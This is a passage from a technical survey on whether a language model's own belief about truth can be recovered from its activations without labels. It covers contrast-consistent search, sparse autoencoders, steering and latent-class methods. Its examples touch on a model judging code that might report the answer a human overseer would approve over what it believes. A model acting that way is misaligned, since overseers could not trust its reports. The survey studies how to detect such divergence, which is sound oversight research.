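*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes the context vector as a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of separate concepts. It assumes that the token vectors are varied, that the text nearly determines every concept, and that any two tokens indicate almost the same distribution of concepts. The last condition reduces both the error and the signal. If the figures of 80% and 20% become 51% and 49%, the error at a probability of 0.99 falls from 1.41 to 0.05. The true log-odds also fall, from 1.35 to 0.04, so they are still smaller than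 the error.

Undoing the mixture is also hard because there may be more concepts than coordinates, in which case many different lists of log-probabilities give the same vector. The paper's method looks for a solution in which few concepts are active for any one text. The researchers tested it on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 27 counterfactual pairs that each differed in one concept. Features from the best version had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with estimates made using labels. *Sparse autoencoders*, a standard label-free method that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, reached about 0.6 to 0.7. Neither method identifies which concept each feature represents.

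### Filtered datasets

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, avoid assumptions about how the concepts depend on one another. They treat a concept as a direction a in a hidden space, and its value for a case z as the dot product a · z. An unknown nonlinear mixing function maps different cases to different observations. The researchers have a base dataset and several others that someone has filtered by the value of one or more concepts, for example by keeping mostly pictures of dark red objects. If the filter selects cases near a value b with normally distributed noise of variance σ², the filtered density is

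$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\exp\Big\{-\frac{(a\cdot z-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big\}.$$

Dividing a filtered dataset's density by the base density p(z) leaves only the filter, and a classifier can estimate this ratio, as in nonlinear ICA. The concepts can therefore be correlated in any way in the base data. The filters must be varied enough, however. For example, for every two concepts, some dataset must be filtered by the first but not the second. Training then recovers each concept's value up to order, scale and a shift.

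Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts, regardless of the hidden space's dimension. The general theorem on nonlinear ICA requires 2m + 1 conditions, where m is the total number of factors behind the data. In simulations with two to four concepts, linear regression recovered the concepts' values with an R² between 0.94 and 0.99.

For a belief and an approved answer, four datasets could be enough: the base data, one set filtered by the belief, one filtered by the approved answer, and one filtered by both at different levels. The method works even if nobody knows which filter produced which dataset, but it requires all four datasets. Although people can sort statements by what they themselves accept, sorting them by what a model believes would require the measurement that the method is supposed to provide.

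Rajendran and colleagues also apply their ideas to truthfulness in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They assume the model already represents truth linearly and use pairs of answers labeled true and false. Changing the model's activations raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 25.7% to 29.5%. Because the experiment relies on labels and assumes a linear representation, it doesn't test whether one can recover truth without labels.

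### Pairs of texts and sparse changes

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) use pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all, without needing to know which. They assume that the activation is a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac. The difference between two activations is then a linear function of the changes in the concepts, and unchanged concepts cancel. An encoder maps each difference to a list of estimated changes, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the difference from that list. A limit on the average number of nonzero changes keeps the list sparse.

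Suppose there are two concepts, and a third of the pairs change only the first, a third only the second, and a third both. The true description has 4/3 nonzero changes on average. Describing the same pairs by the sum and the difference of the concepts normally takes two, because a change in either concept alters both. The sparsity limit therefore excludes this blend. The theorem recovers every concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale, under these further assumptions:

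- The changes that occur span as many dimensions as there are varying concepts, and the matrix A keeps those concepts distinct.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them change all the others.
- The sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution, so that two changes almost never cancel exactly.

The second assumption requires that the belief and the approved answer each sometimes change without the other. A yes/no belief violates the third assumption. Suppose the belief and the approved answer are each 0 or 1, and that both flip in the same direction in 90% of pairs, only the belief flips in 5%, and only the approved answer flips in 5%. The true description then has 1.9 changes per pair on average. If we replace the belief with the difference between the belief and the approved answer, the average falls to 1.05, because the difference stays the same when both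 flip together. This replacement satisfies the sparsity limit, so a solution that fits the data perfectly may have no coordinate for the belief.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They measured how well the features matched the known labels with the mean correlation coefficient:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
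|---|---|---|---|
| Words with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The advantage is large on the artificial word data and small on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA labels record what the test's builders accept as true, so a score of 0.76 can't show whether the feature tracks the truth, the model's belief or the approved answer. The pairs also came from datasets that researchers built to contrast particular properties, although the paper proposes pairing texts at random in practice.

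### Imperfect fit and earlier layers

Roeder's theorem requires two models to assign exactly the same probabilities, and it covers only the last layer. Real models' probabilities match only approximately, and researchers often place truth probes in the middle layers.

Two models can assign nearly the same probabilities and still have very different vectors. Suppose they agree except that one gives a rare token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, is then only about 0.000006. But the token's log-odds, which the proof uses to solve for the context vector, differ by 6.9. According to Nelson and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a small divergence doesn't guarantee similar last-layer representations. Nielsen's group also found another measure of distance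 between models, and a small distance by that measure does guarantee similar representations.

For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues split the network into an encoder, which computes the activation, and the remaining layers, which turn it into the output. They assume that training determines the output uniquely, and that the remaining layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The activations of any two perfectly trained models then agree, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

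$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where c_D and Δ don't depend on the model. If the remaining layers preserve distances exactly, L is zero and so is the error. The bound grows quickly from there. With L = 0.01, a distortion of just 1%, the square root is already 0.14, and with L = 1 it is 1.73. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is difficult to test.

They also prove that applying linear ICA to the activations can remove most of the remaining rotation, so that separately trained models agree on individual coordinates up to order and sign. Being reproducible in this way doesn't make a coordinate a belief. Their structural result does recover hidden causes, but it covers networks that reconstruct their input perfectly and needs a further assumption about how the data arose.

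If some direction had no effect on the remaining layers' output, two activations could be far apart along it and still produce the same output, so no finite L would satisfy the condition.

### Steering vectors and probes

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses ignored directions in a proof about *steering*, which means adding a vector v to an activation to change what the model writes. The change in the output scores is approximately αJv, where α is the strength of steering and the matrix J describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v₀ is an ignored direction, and adding it to the steering vector makes no difference because J(v + v₀) = Jv. For example, if the scores depend only on the first of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer equally well.

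The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt. The vocabulary is much larger than the number of coordinates, so such a direction need not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that one exists mainly from the low dimension of the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for 200 prompts occupied about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But with one activation per prompt, the activations for 200 prompts can't occupy more than 200 dimensions in any model. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't directly check whether the unoccupied directions are the ones that have no effect on the output.

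In the experiments, adding a random perpendicular direction to a truthfulness vector barely changed how truthful an automatic classifier rated the model's text, but it did change the model's output. In Llama, steering with the original vector moved the next-token scores by a distance of 206, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 121.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even more than the perpendicular addition did. However, a random vector of the same length is about 1.41 times as far from the original, so if all directions mattered equally, the perpendicular addition would move the scores about 0.71 times as much as the random vector. The ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, the other model they tested, and lower in Llama, between 0.47 and 0.68. The experiments therefore show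 that a classifier can miss differences between steering vectors, but not that the vectors have the same effect on the model.

The proof doesn't show the same ambiguity for probes, because a probe reads an activation without changing it. For example, the probe (0, 1) reads the second coordinate. Adding (1, 0) to the activation leaves this reading unchanged, while adding (1, 5) raises it by 5, even though both additions have the same effect on the output. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues draw this distinction between decoding a property and affecting the output. A probe's weights are ambiguous only along directions in which the activations never vary, and changing the weights along those directions doesn't affect any reading on the data.

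The proof matters when researchers use steering to check a probe. If adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the model's answers, some component of that direction affects the output. But the probe's readings may come mostly from the rest of the direction, which may have no effect on the output. A successful steering test therefore can't confirm that the probe reads the model's belief.

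## Assumptions that would make truth identifiable from activations

The theorems about positive pairs, contexts and latent classes don't mention truth, so to apply them to a language model we have to decide which latent factors underlie the activations, which observations to compare, and what changes between them. These decisions extrapolate from theorems about other kinds of data. We can't check them directly because we don't observe the model's belief, but we can use the mathematics to work out what training would recover if they were right.

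Four kinds of comparison are available: two statements with the same truth value, two statements with opposite truth values, several readings of one statement with unrelated errors, and similar statements in different contexts.

### Pairs that keep truth fixed

The simplest pairs are paraphrases, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital city is Canberra". The observations are the activations at the end of each sentence, and the latent factors are the proposition (what the sentence asserts) and the wording. Since the proposition stays the same and the wording changes, von Kügelgen and colleagues would call the proposition "content" and the wording "style". If meaning behaved like a set of continuous factors, as their theorem assumes, training would recover the proposition up to an invertible map.

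But a paraphrase preserves the whole proposition, not only its truth value, so the recovered block would be the whole meaning of the sentence. In a given context, the model's belief is one function of this meaning, the approved answer is another, and whether the sentence mentions a country is a third. The theorem doesn't determine which of these functions is the belief. Twenty propositions can be labeled "true" or "false" in 1,048,576 ways, and every labeling is a function of the meaning. Under the rules of Yao and colleagues, adding a translation or a third paraphrase wouldn't help, because it would share the meaning too.

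To isolate truth, the members of a pair should share a truth value and nothing else. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" could be paired with "Seven is a prime number". But building such pairs requires knowing which statements are true, so the pairs would contain the labels outright. Von Kügelgen and colleagues concede that even ordinary alterations rely on human knowledge, which is arguably a weak form of supervision.

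Pairing statements by human label would also train the encoder to recover the wrong variable. Suppose that both statements in each pair have the same label, and that the model's belief agrees with the label on 95% of statements. The label is then constant within every pair, but the belief differs in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. By the theorem's definitions, the label is content and the belief is style, so the best encoder would recover the label and discard the model's disagreements with it.

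One could avoid labels by pairing sentences from the same document, assuming that some authors are more reliable than others. But the paired sentences would also share a topic, a style and an author, each of which would be easier to learn than reliability.

### Pairs that reverse truth

A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and so do the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question. The latent factors are now the belief, the topic, the wording and the opinion of any speaker in the text. The assumption is that the belief reverses in every pair. One can then look for a function g of the activation that satisfies

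$$g(x^{-}) = -\,g(x^{+}),$$

where x⁺ and x⁻ come from the two members of a pair. Contrast-consistent search uses the same idea when it requires two probabilities to sum to one.

This is an improvement on paraphrases, because it rules out everything that stays the same. If g depended only on the topic, g(x⁻) would equal g(x⁺), and both would have to be zero. But the belief is not the only factor that reverses:

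| Factor | Paraphrases | Statement and negation | Two statements with the same human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's belief | Same | Reverses | Usually the same |
| Approved answer | Same | Reverses | Same |
| Opinion of a speaker in the text | Same | Reverses | Varies |
| Topic | Same | Same | Varies |
| Presence of "not" | Same | Reverses | Varies |

The wording differs within each pair because only one sentence contains "not". Researchers can subtract the average activation of the negated sentences from each negated sentence's activation, and do the same for the plain sentences. This removes any effect of "not" that is the same for every question, but leaves effects that depend on the question. For example, a feature could be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No" on questions about geography, and the opposite on all other questions. This feature changes sign within every pair but has nothing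 to do with truth. A proof about contrast-consistent search extends this example to any feature of the question.

A speaker's opinion reverses when a statement is negated, because people who accept a statement normally reject its negation. The reversal therefore doesn't show whether a probe has found the speaker's opinion or the model's belief. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that testing whether two concepts vary separately requires seeing one change while the other stays the same. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until someone brings a magnet.

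To separate the model's belief from the speaker's opinion, one could use a pair of prompts in which the statement stays the same but the speaker changes to someone with the opposite view. Some experiments use paired prompts in a similar way to remove the effects of instructions. The theorem would require the model's belief to stay exactly the same when the speaker changes, which is doubtful for a model that has learned to continue text in character.

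Exact reversal under negation is also doubtful, at least in the early layers where probes for plain statements rank negated ones backwards, as if the model had not yet processed the "not". Adding "not" barely changes the feature these probes detect, so a search for features that reverse would miss it.

### A yes/no belief does not fit the continuous theorems

Even ideal pairs would leave a mathematical problem, because von Kügelgen and colleagues' loss, the disagreement within pairs minus the entropy of the output, penalizes an encoder that outputs only a yes/no belief. To see how the penalty grows, suppose that the model believes half of the statements. An encoder places these statements evenly in one interval of width w, and all the others evenly in a second interval of the same width. The density is 1/(2w) inside the intervals, so the entropy is log(2w):

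| Width of each interval | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.61 |
| 0.01 | −3.91 |
| 0.001 | −6.21 |

As the intervals shrink to two points, the encoder approaches a pure yes/no answer, and its entropy falls toward minus infinity.

An encoder can achieve a much lower loss by using the rest of its output range to encode something else. It could place believed statements in the upper half of the range and the others in the lower half, then order the statements within each half by some feature of their style. If that feature is evenly distributed and varies independently within pairs, the entropy is zero and the average disagreement is 1/24, for a loss of about 0.042. The belief would still be readable, because a threshold at 0.5 separates the two halves. But suppose the pairs also share a continuous factor, such as how technical the topic is. An encoder that outputs the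 percentile of that factor has a loss of zero, which is lower than the loss of any encoder that reads the belief in this way.

The penalty is finite in practice because InfoNCE uses a limited number of random candidates. With eight candidates, an encoder that encodes only a balanced yes/no belief can rule out about half of the wrong ones, reducing the loss from 2.08 to about 1.45 at best. Encoding a topic with a thousand equally common values would reduce the loss far more, to about 0.005, so training would favor the topic over the belief.

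One possible remedy is to replace the yes/no belief with a *credence*, the probability that the model assigns to a statement. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent such probabilities. It uses sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and influences each symbol. Linear probes could recover the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each possible state from a language model's activations. However, the probes were trained on the correct probabilities, and these were about the states of artificial sequences, not the truth of sentences. The result makes a continuous credence plausible but doesn't show that it could be found without labels.

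Credences also need to be well spread. Suppose a model is at least 99% sure, one way or the other, about 80% of statements. An encoder with evenly distributed outputs must use 80% of its range for these statements, so it magnifies the difference between a credence of 0.998 and one of 0.999. If the credences for two paraphrases differed by that much, the encoder's outputs would differ substantially, and credence would count as style under the theorem.

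The recovered credence would also lack a scale, because the theorem allows any invertible map. Paraphrase pairs don't show which output corresponds to a credence of 0.5. Adding negation pairs would fix this midpoint, because if the credences of a statement and its negation add up to one, they can be equal only at 0.5. But an evaluator's degree of confidence has the same midpoint and would also satisfy this condition.

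### Three readings with unrelated errors

Latent-class models, the theory behind the three medical tests, don't need continuous factors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) traces the idea of estimating raters' error rates without known answers back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979. For a language model, the latent factor is one yes/no variable, either the truth of a statement or the model's belief about it. The views are three readings of that variable, such as three probes, three differently worded questions or the verdicts of three models. The readings must be *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the variable's value is known, an error in one reading gives no information about errors in the others.

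Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, show how to solve this model with simple algebra. They wanted to combine cheap and unreliable labeling rules, but the calculation is the same for any three readings. Write the truth as Y = 1 or Y = −1, and each reading λ_i in the same way. The average of λ_iY is a scaled accuracy a_i, equal to twice the accuracy minus one. It can't be computed from the readings alone, because Y is unobserved. But Y² = 1, so conditional independence gives

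$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_iY]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_jY] = a_i a_j.$$

The left side is the proportion of questions on which two readings agree minus the proportion on which they disagree, so we can compute it without labels.

Suppose that half of the statements are true, and that the readings are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on true and false statements alike. Their scaled accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A statistician who sees only the products can work backwards:

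$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8,\qquad a_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.24}{0.32}} = 0.6,\qquad a_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32\times 0.24}{0.48}} = 0.4.$$

Reversing all three signs gives the same products, so accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well. This reversal swaps "true" and "false", and Fu and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the sources are better than random on average. Two readings would not be enough, because their single product, 0.48, could be 0.8 × 0.6 (accuracies of 90% and 80%) or 0.96 × 0.5 (98% and 75%).

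The accuracies also give the probability that each statement is true. If all three readings are positive, the probability is about 99%. If only the most accurate reading is positive, it is about 49%.

This approach also extends to activations, because Allman and colleagues prove that each reading can be a vector of continuous numbers. The vectors must be conditionally independent, and each must have a different distribution for true and false statements. These distributions can then be recovered, up to swapping the labels "true" and "false". The theorem doesn't require a smooth mixing function or a continuous belief, so in theory it suits a yes/no belief better than the theorems about encoders.

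Independence is much harder to achieve for vectors, however. If the three vectors come from three layers of one model, then even among true sentences, the topic in one layer predicts the topic in the next, so the vectors are not conditionally independent.

### What the readings may have in common

The algebra recovers whichever yes/no variable makes the readings independent, which may not be the truth. Suppose the readings are independent given a common opinion, and match that opinion 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the opinion is right on 75% of statements, and the readings depend on the truth only through the opinion, they are right 70%, 65% and 60% of the time. The method would still report 90%, 80% and 70%. Each combination of readings is as frequent as it would be if the readings were independent given the truth and matched it at those higher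 rates, so no further analysis of the readings could distinguish the two cases.

The problem is milder when two readings share only some of their errors. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) notes that the shared errors distort the estimates in a way that labeled data would avoid. In the example, they might raise the first product from 0.48 to 0.60. The estimated accuracies would then be 95%, 84% and 68%, which is too high for the two readings that share errors and too low for the independent one.

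If the errors may depend on one another in any way, the readings give no information about how many statements are true. Chen and colleagues prove this by supposing that the readings have the same distribution for true statements as for false ones. Every proportion of true statements from 0 to 100% then fits the data. Assuming that true statements get at least as many positive readings as false ones doesn't help, because identical distributions satisfy this too. Chen and colleagues consider dependence plausible because language models share training texts, benchmarks and alignment procedures.

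Outside information about a reading's accuracy does help. Suppose we know that a reading accepts at least 90% of true statements and rejects at least 90% of false ones. If it accepts half of all statements, the bounds of Chen and colleagues put the proportion of true statements between 44% and 56%. But someone must have checked the reading against trusted answers to know its accuracy.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the dependence directly. They asked seven models, with three kinds of prompts, whether given answers agreed with a reference answer, and collected ten ratings per item from each combination of model and prompt. If two ratings of the same item have correlation ρ, then N ratings are worth

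$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On a balanced set of items, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. At ρ = 0.5, even a million ratings would be worth only two.

They then fitted the standard latent-class model, with 95% confidence intervals for how often each language model accepts a wrong answer. In all 42 settings, the interval did not contain the value computed from human labels. After they added a parameter for the correlation, intervals for the same rate and for the proportion of correct answers contained the human-based values 90% of the time on the balanced set. The corrected model needs five ratings per item and assumes a particular form of dependence. Without labels, it also can't be used to detect a language model that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, because swapping the names "right" and "wrong" makes such a model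 look reliable.

Repeated ratings from one model are a hard case, and more varied sources can do better. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) reports competitive results on real data even where the classifiers' errors were not exactly independent. Fu and colleagues matched or improved on earlier methods on standard benchmarks. Moderate dependence between errors is therefore tolerable when the aim is to predict human labels. In recovering a belief, the greater danger is that all the readings share an error because they all follow the approved answer.

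### More than two groups

There may also be more than two groups to distinguish. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) allows a statement to be true, false or neither. The theorems of Allman and colleagues assume that one knows the number of groups, r, and for yes/no readings a sufficient number is

$$2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two groups need three readings, and three or four groups need five. Counting unknowns can be misleading here. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three groups and four readings, which has 14 unknowns, while the data supply 15 independent frequencies. This looks like enough, but infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same frequencies.

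If a belief and an opinion both influence the readings, there are four groups, one for each combination. One could normally recover the groups from five conditionally independent readings, but not which combination each group represents. Four groups can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which correspond to the belief, the opinion and whether the two agree. *Blessing of Dependence* (2022) proves that one can identify several yes/no variables if each has three readings of its own. Here that would require three readings that respond to the belief but not to the opinion, and nobody has a way to certify even one.

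### Natural latents

A related theory asks when two observers with different models of the world must have a variable in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, as the three readings were.
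- *Redundancy*: each of the two observables is enough on its own to determine the latent variable.

Their example is the temperature of a gas. Either of two distant regions is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the regions' detailed states are unrelated.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. They assume that Bob's variable also makes X₁ and X₂ independent. It must therefore account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including a natural variable of Alice's. Conversely, Bob's variable could be X₁ or X₂, and Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of it in either case only if X₁ and X₂ each determine hers. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

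To apply this to truth, let Alice be a person and Bob a language model. A single reading with 90% accuracy is far from determining whether a statement is true, because on balanced questions it leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Two separate batches of 25 independent readings, each right 80% of the time, would come much closer, because the majority in each batch would be wrong only about 0.04% of the time. The truth is then almost natural, and any observer who explains the two batches with a mediating variable has nearly all the information about the truth.

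The choice of observables determines which variable is the natural latent, because any two natural latents over the same observables are equivalent. If the observables are two panels of independent medical tests, the latent might be whether a patient has an infection. If they are two sets of doctors' notes, it might be the diagnosis that doctors accept, and a language model learns mostly from texts like these notes. The theorem also assumes that both observers make the same predictions about the observables, which is false if the model predicts them better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell add that natural latents don't always exist. When one does, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible but doesn't show how to find the variable in the activations.

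### Context as an auxiliary variable

The remaining approach uses single activations and a record of the context u in which each statement appeared. The latent factors are the credence, the approved answer and everything else in the activation. Hyvärinen and colleagues require the factors to be independent within each context, and the contexts to change the factors' distributions in sufficiently different ways. Each factor would then have its own output, separating the credence from the approved answer, but the method would not identify which output was the credence.

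Some contexts could shift the credence on its own. For example, prompts to the model that judges code for a human engineer could include a test log the engineer hasn't seen, which should change what the model believes about bugs. Other prompts could describe the engineer as careful or careless, which should change the approved answer. Writing these prompts doesn't require knowing which programs contain bugs.

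One obstacle is the number of contexts the theorem requires. It assumes as many factors as coordinates, so an activation with 4,096 coordinates would need 8,193 suitable contexts. Compressing the activations to 20 coordinates would reduce this to 41, if the compression preserves the credence. The theorem also assumes that the mixing function is the same in every context. This assumption fails if a prompt changes how the model encodes its credence, not just the credence itself.

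Independence within contexts is harder to arrange because the model's belief and the approved answer usually agree. Researchers could select programs on which the two agree no more often than chance, but to do that they would already have to know what the model believes.

A yes/no belief causes a further problem, because the proof takes derivatives with respect to each factor, and a variable with only two values has none. If b is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and λ(u) is the log-odds of "true" in context u, then

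$$\log p(b \mid u) = b\,\lambda(u) - \log\!\big(1+e^{\lambda(u)}\big).$$

The context acts only through the number λ(u), which makes this what Hyvärinen and colleagues call a conditionally exponential factor of order 1. The assumption of variability can't hold if all the factors are of order 1. A credence is continuous and has derivatives, but that may not be enough, because its order is also 1 if its log-odds are normally distributed and each context shifts only the mean. At best the weaker theorem would then apply, and it could leave the credence mixed with other factors.

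### Choosing among a few candidates

All these approaches may leave several candidates for the belief. Collin Burns, first author on the contrast-consistent search paper, has argued that this need not prevent researchers from recovering the belief, because a model may consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Tracking whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it often helps a model predict text, while tracking what one particular celebrity would think of it rarely does. If researchers could list every feature that passes the consistency tests, and the belief were on the list, they would need only a little more information to identify it.

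Each yes/no answer can at best halve the list of candidates, so eight candidates need three answers and 1,024 need ten. Burns expects that one to three bits would usually remain, which means two to eight candidates. With twenty propositions and no restriction on the candidates, it would take twenty bits, or one label per proposition. Assuming that there are only a few candidates therefore replaces most of the labels that would otherwise be needed.

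Burns also hopes to obtain the last bits without labels. On questions too hard for any human, the feature for what people would say should be close to 50%, while a more capable model's belief should be confident. This works only if people recognize what they don't know. If the engineer finds no bugs and confidently approves the answer "zero", the feature for what people would say would also be confident, and the test would not distinguish it from the model's belief.

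The candidates also may not form a short list. If two features each assign probabilities that sum to one within every pair, so does any weighted average of them. Only the confidence requirement penalizes the average, and only on questions where the two features disagree. If they disagree on 5% of questions, the average is as confident as the originals on the other 95%. Burns expects a short list partly because of the idea that features correspond to directions in activation space, but Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this idea has no identifiability guarantee.

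Finally, the model's belief has to be among the candidates. Burns acknowledges that a model could have knowledge about the world without computing whether a given sentence about it is true. In that case, none of the candidates would be the belief, and no number of further bits could identify it.

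## Impossibility proofs for truth and honest answers

Choosing the model's belief from a short list of candidates works only if the training objective has already excluded nearly everything else. Burns and colleagues expected the objective of contrast-consistent search (CCS) to do this. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that it excludes almost nothing. For every possible set of yes/no answers to the questions, some probe gives those answers and has the lowest possible loss.

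### Any list of answers can have zero loss

For each question q, let x⁺ be the text that answers "Yes" and x⁻ the text that answers "No". The probe assigns each text a probability p of being true. The CCS loss for one question is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big[p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}),\,p(x^{-})\}^2.$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Both terms are necessary because a probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss.

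Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem needs only a substitution. Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then

$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

where the second equation holds because either h or 1 − h is zero. The loss is zero, and the probe's answer to every question is h(q). The function h could be the truth, but it could also be whether the question has an even number of letters, or the result of a separate coin toss for each question. The proof doesn't mention the language model, so using a better model would not change the result.

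The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe p gives the yes/no answers f, and we want a probe with the same loss that gives some other answers g. On the questions where f and g agree, we leave the probabilities alone. Where they disagree, we replace both probabilities in the pair by one minus their value. Farquhar and colleagues write this with a continuous version of "exclusive or":

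$$a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a, \qquad p'(x^{\pm}) = p(x^{\pm}) \oplus \big[f(q) \oplus g(q)\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 where f and g disagree and 0 elsewhere, so combining it with a probability p gives 1 − p where they disagree and leaves p unchanged elsewhere.

For example, suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. Reversing the answer gives 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair sums to 1.1 and the second to 0.9, so the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. But the confidence loss falls from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01. The theorem therefore uses a symmetric confidence loss, the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.01 before and after the reversal. The asymmetry of the original loss doesn't help to find the truth, because the loss is lower for whichever pair sums to less than one, regardless of which answer is right.

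If "true" and "false" were swapped for every question, one label would be enough to undo the swap. Here each answer can be reversed separately, so labels for 500 questions would put no constraint on the answer to the next one. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to Locatello and colleagues' theorem about disentangled representations.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems prove that these probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them.

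How much linearity helps depends on the number of questions. With 600 questions and activations with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and must satisfy 1,200 conditions, one for each text, to produce a given list of answers. CCS first subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts and of the "No" texts. If the activations are otherwise linearly independent, the probe can produce every list of answers except all "yes" and all "no", and scaling up its weights brings the loss as close to zero as we like. With 100,000 questions, there would be 200,000 conditions for the same 4,096 weights, and the probe could produce almost none of the possible lists.

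Testing the probe on new questions also helps, because a probe fitted to coin tosses would not be expected to be confident and consistent on them. But a probe that tracks the opinion of a speaker in the text could also pass this test.

One could avoid the theorems' conclusion by assuming that the belief is the only feature a linear probe can read that also reverses in every pair. A weaker assumption is that training finds the belief before any other such feature, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument for this. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the optimizer and the model, and the most prominent feature may not be knowledge. In their experiments, it was sometimes a character's opinion.

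### Adding more rules of logic

CCS uses only the logical rule for negation. One could also require a probe to respect "and", "or" and "if". Suppose there are ten independent statements, meaning that the truth values of any nine leave the tenth open. Each can be true or false, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible assignments. For each assignment, the rules of logic determine the value of every compound built from the ten statements, so all 1,024 assignments satisfy all the rules.

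The rules still exclude many labelings. Ten independent statements and the 45 sentences that join two of them with "and" make 55 sentences, and there are about 36 quadrillion ways to label these true or false. The rule for "and" leaves only 1,024 labelings, and further rules of logic can't reduce that number. Each remaining labeling describes a way the world could be, and logic doesn't determine which one is actual. In general, n independent statements leave 2ⁿ labelings. Fewer remain when statements depend on one another. If one statement implies another, for example, only three of the four combinations are possible.

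Burns and colleagues' test with "and" doesn't solve this problem. It excludes a labeling that swaps "true" and "false" everywhere, including in the compounds. But if A is true and B is false, we could swap only their two labels and then work out the label for "A and B" again. It would still be "false", and the labeling would break no rule.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of people whom a model simulates to satisfy any added rules too. They also doubt Burns's expectation that there would be few candidates, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe is useful for predicting text from the internet.

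Real people contradict themselves, so strict consistency rules might exclude some of these simulated beliefs. But the model's own beliefs may also contain contradictions, in which case the rules would exclude the beliefs we want and could keep those of a more consistent simulated character.

Getting around the counting argument requires information about the actual world, either as labels or as an assumption that only a few assignments are plausible.

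### Rewarding correct answers

Developers could train a model to report its beliefs instead of searching its activations for them. Friedl and colleagues study this approach with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect chance variables, decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision marks information the decision-maker has when choosing.

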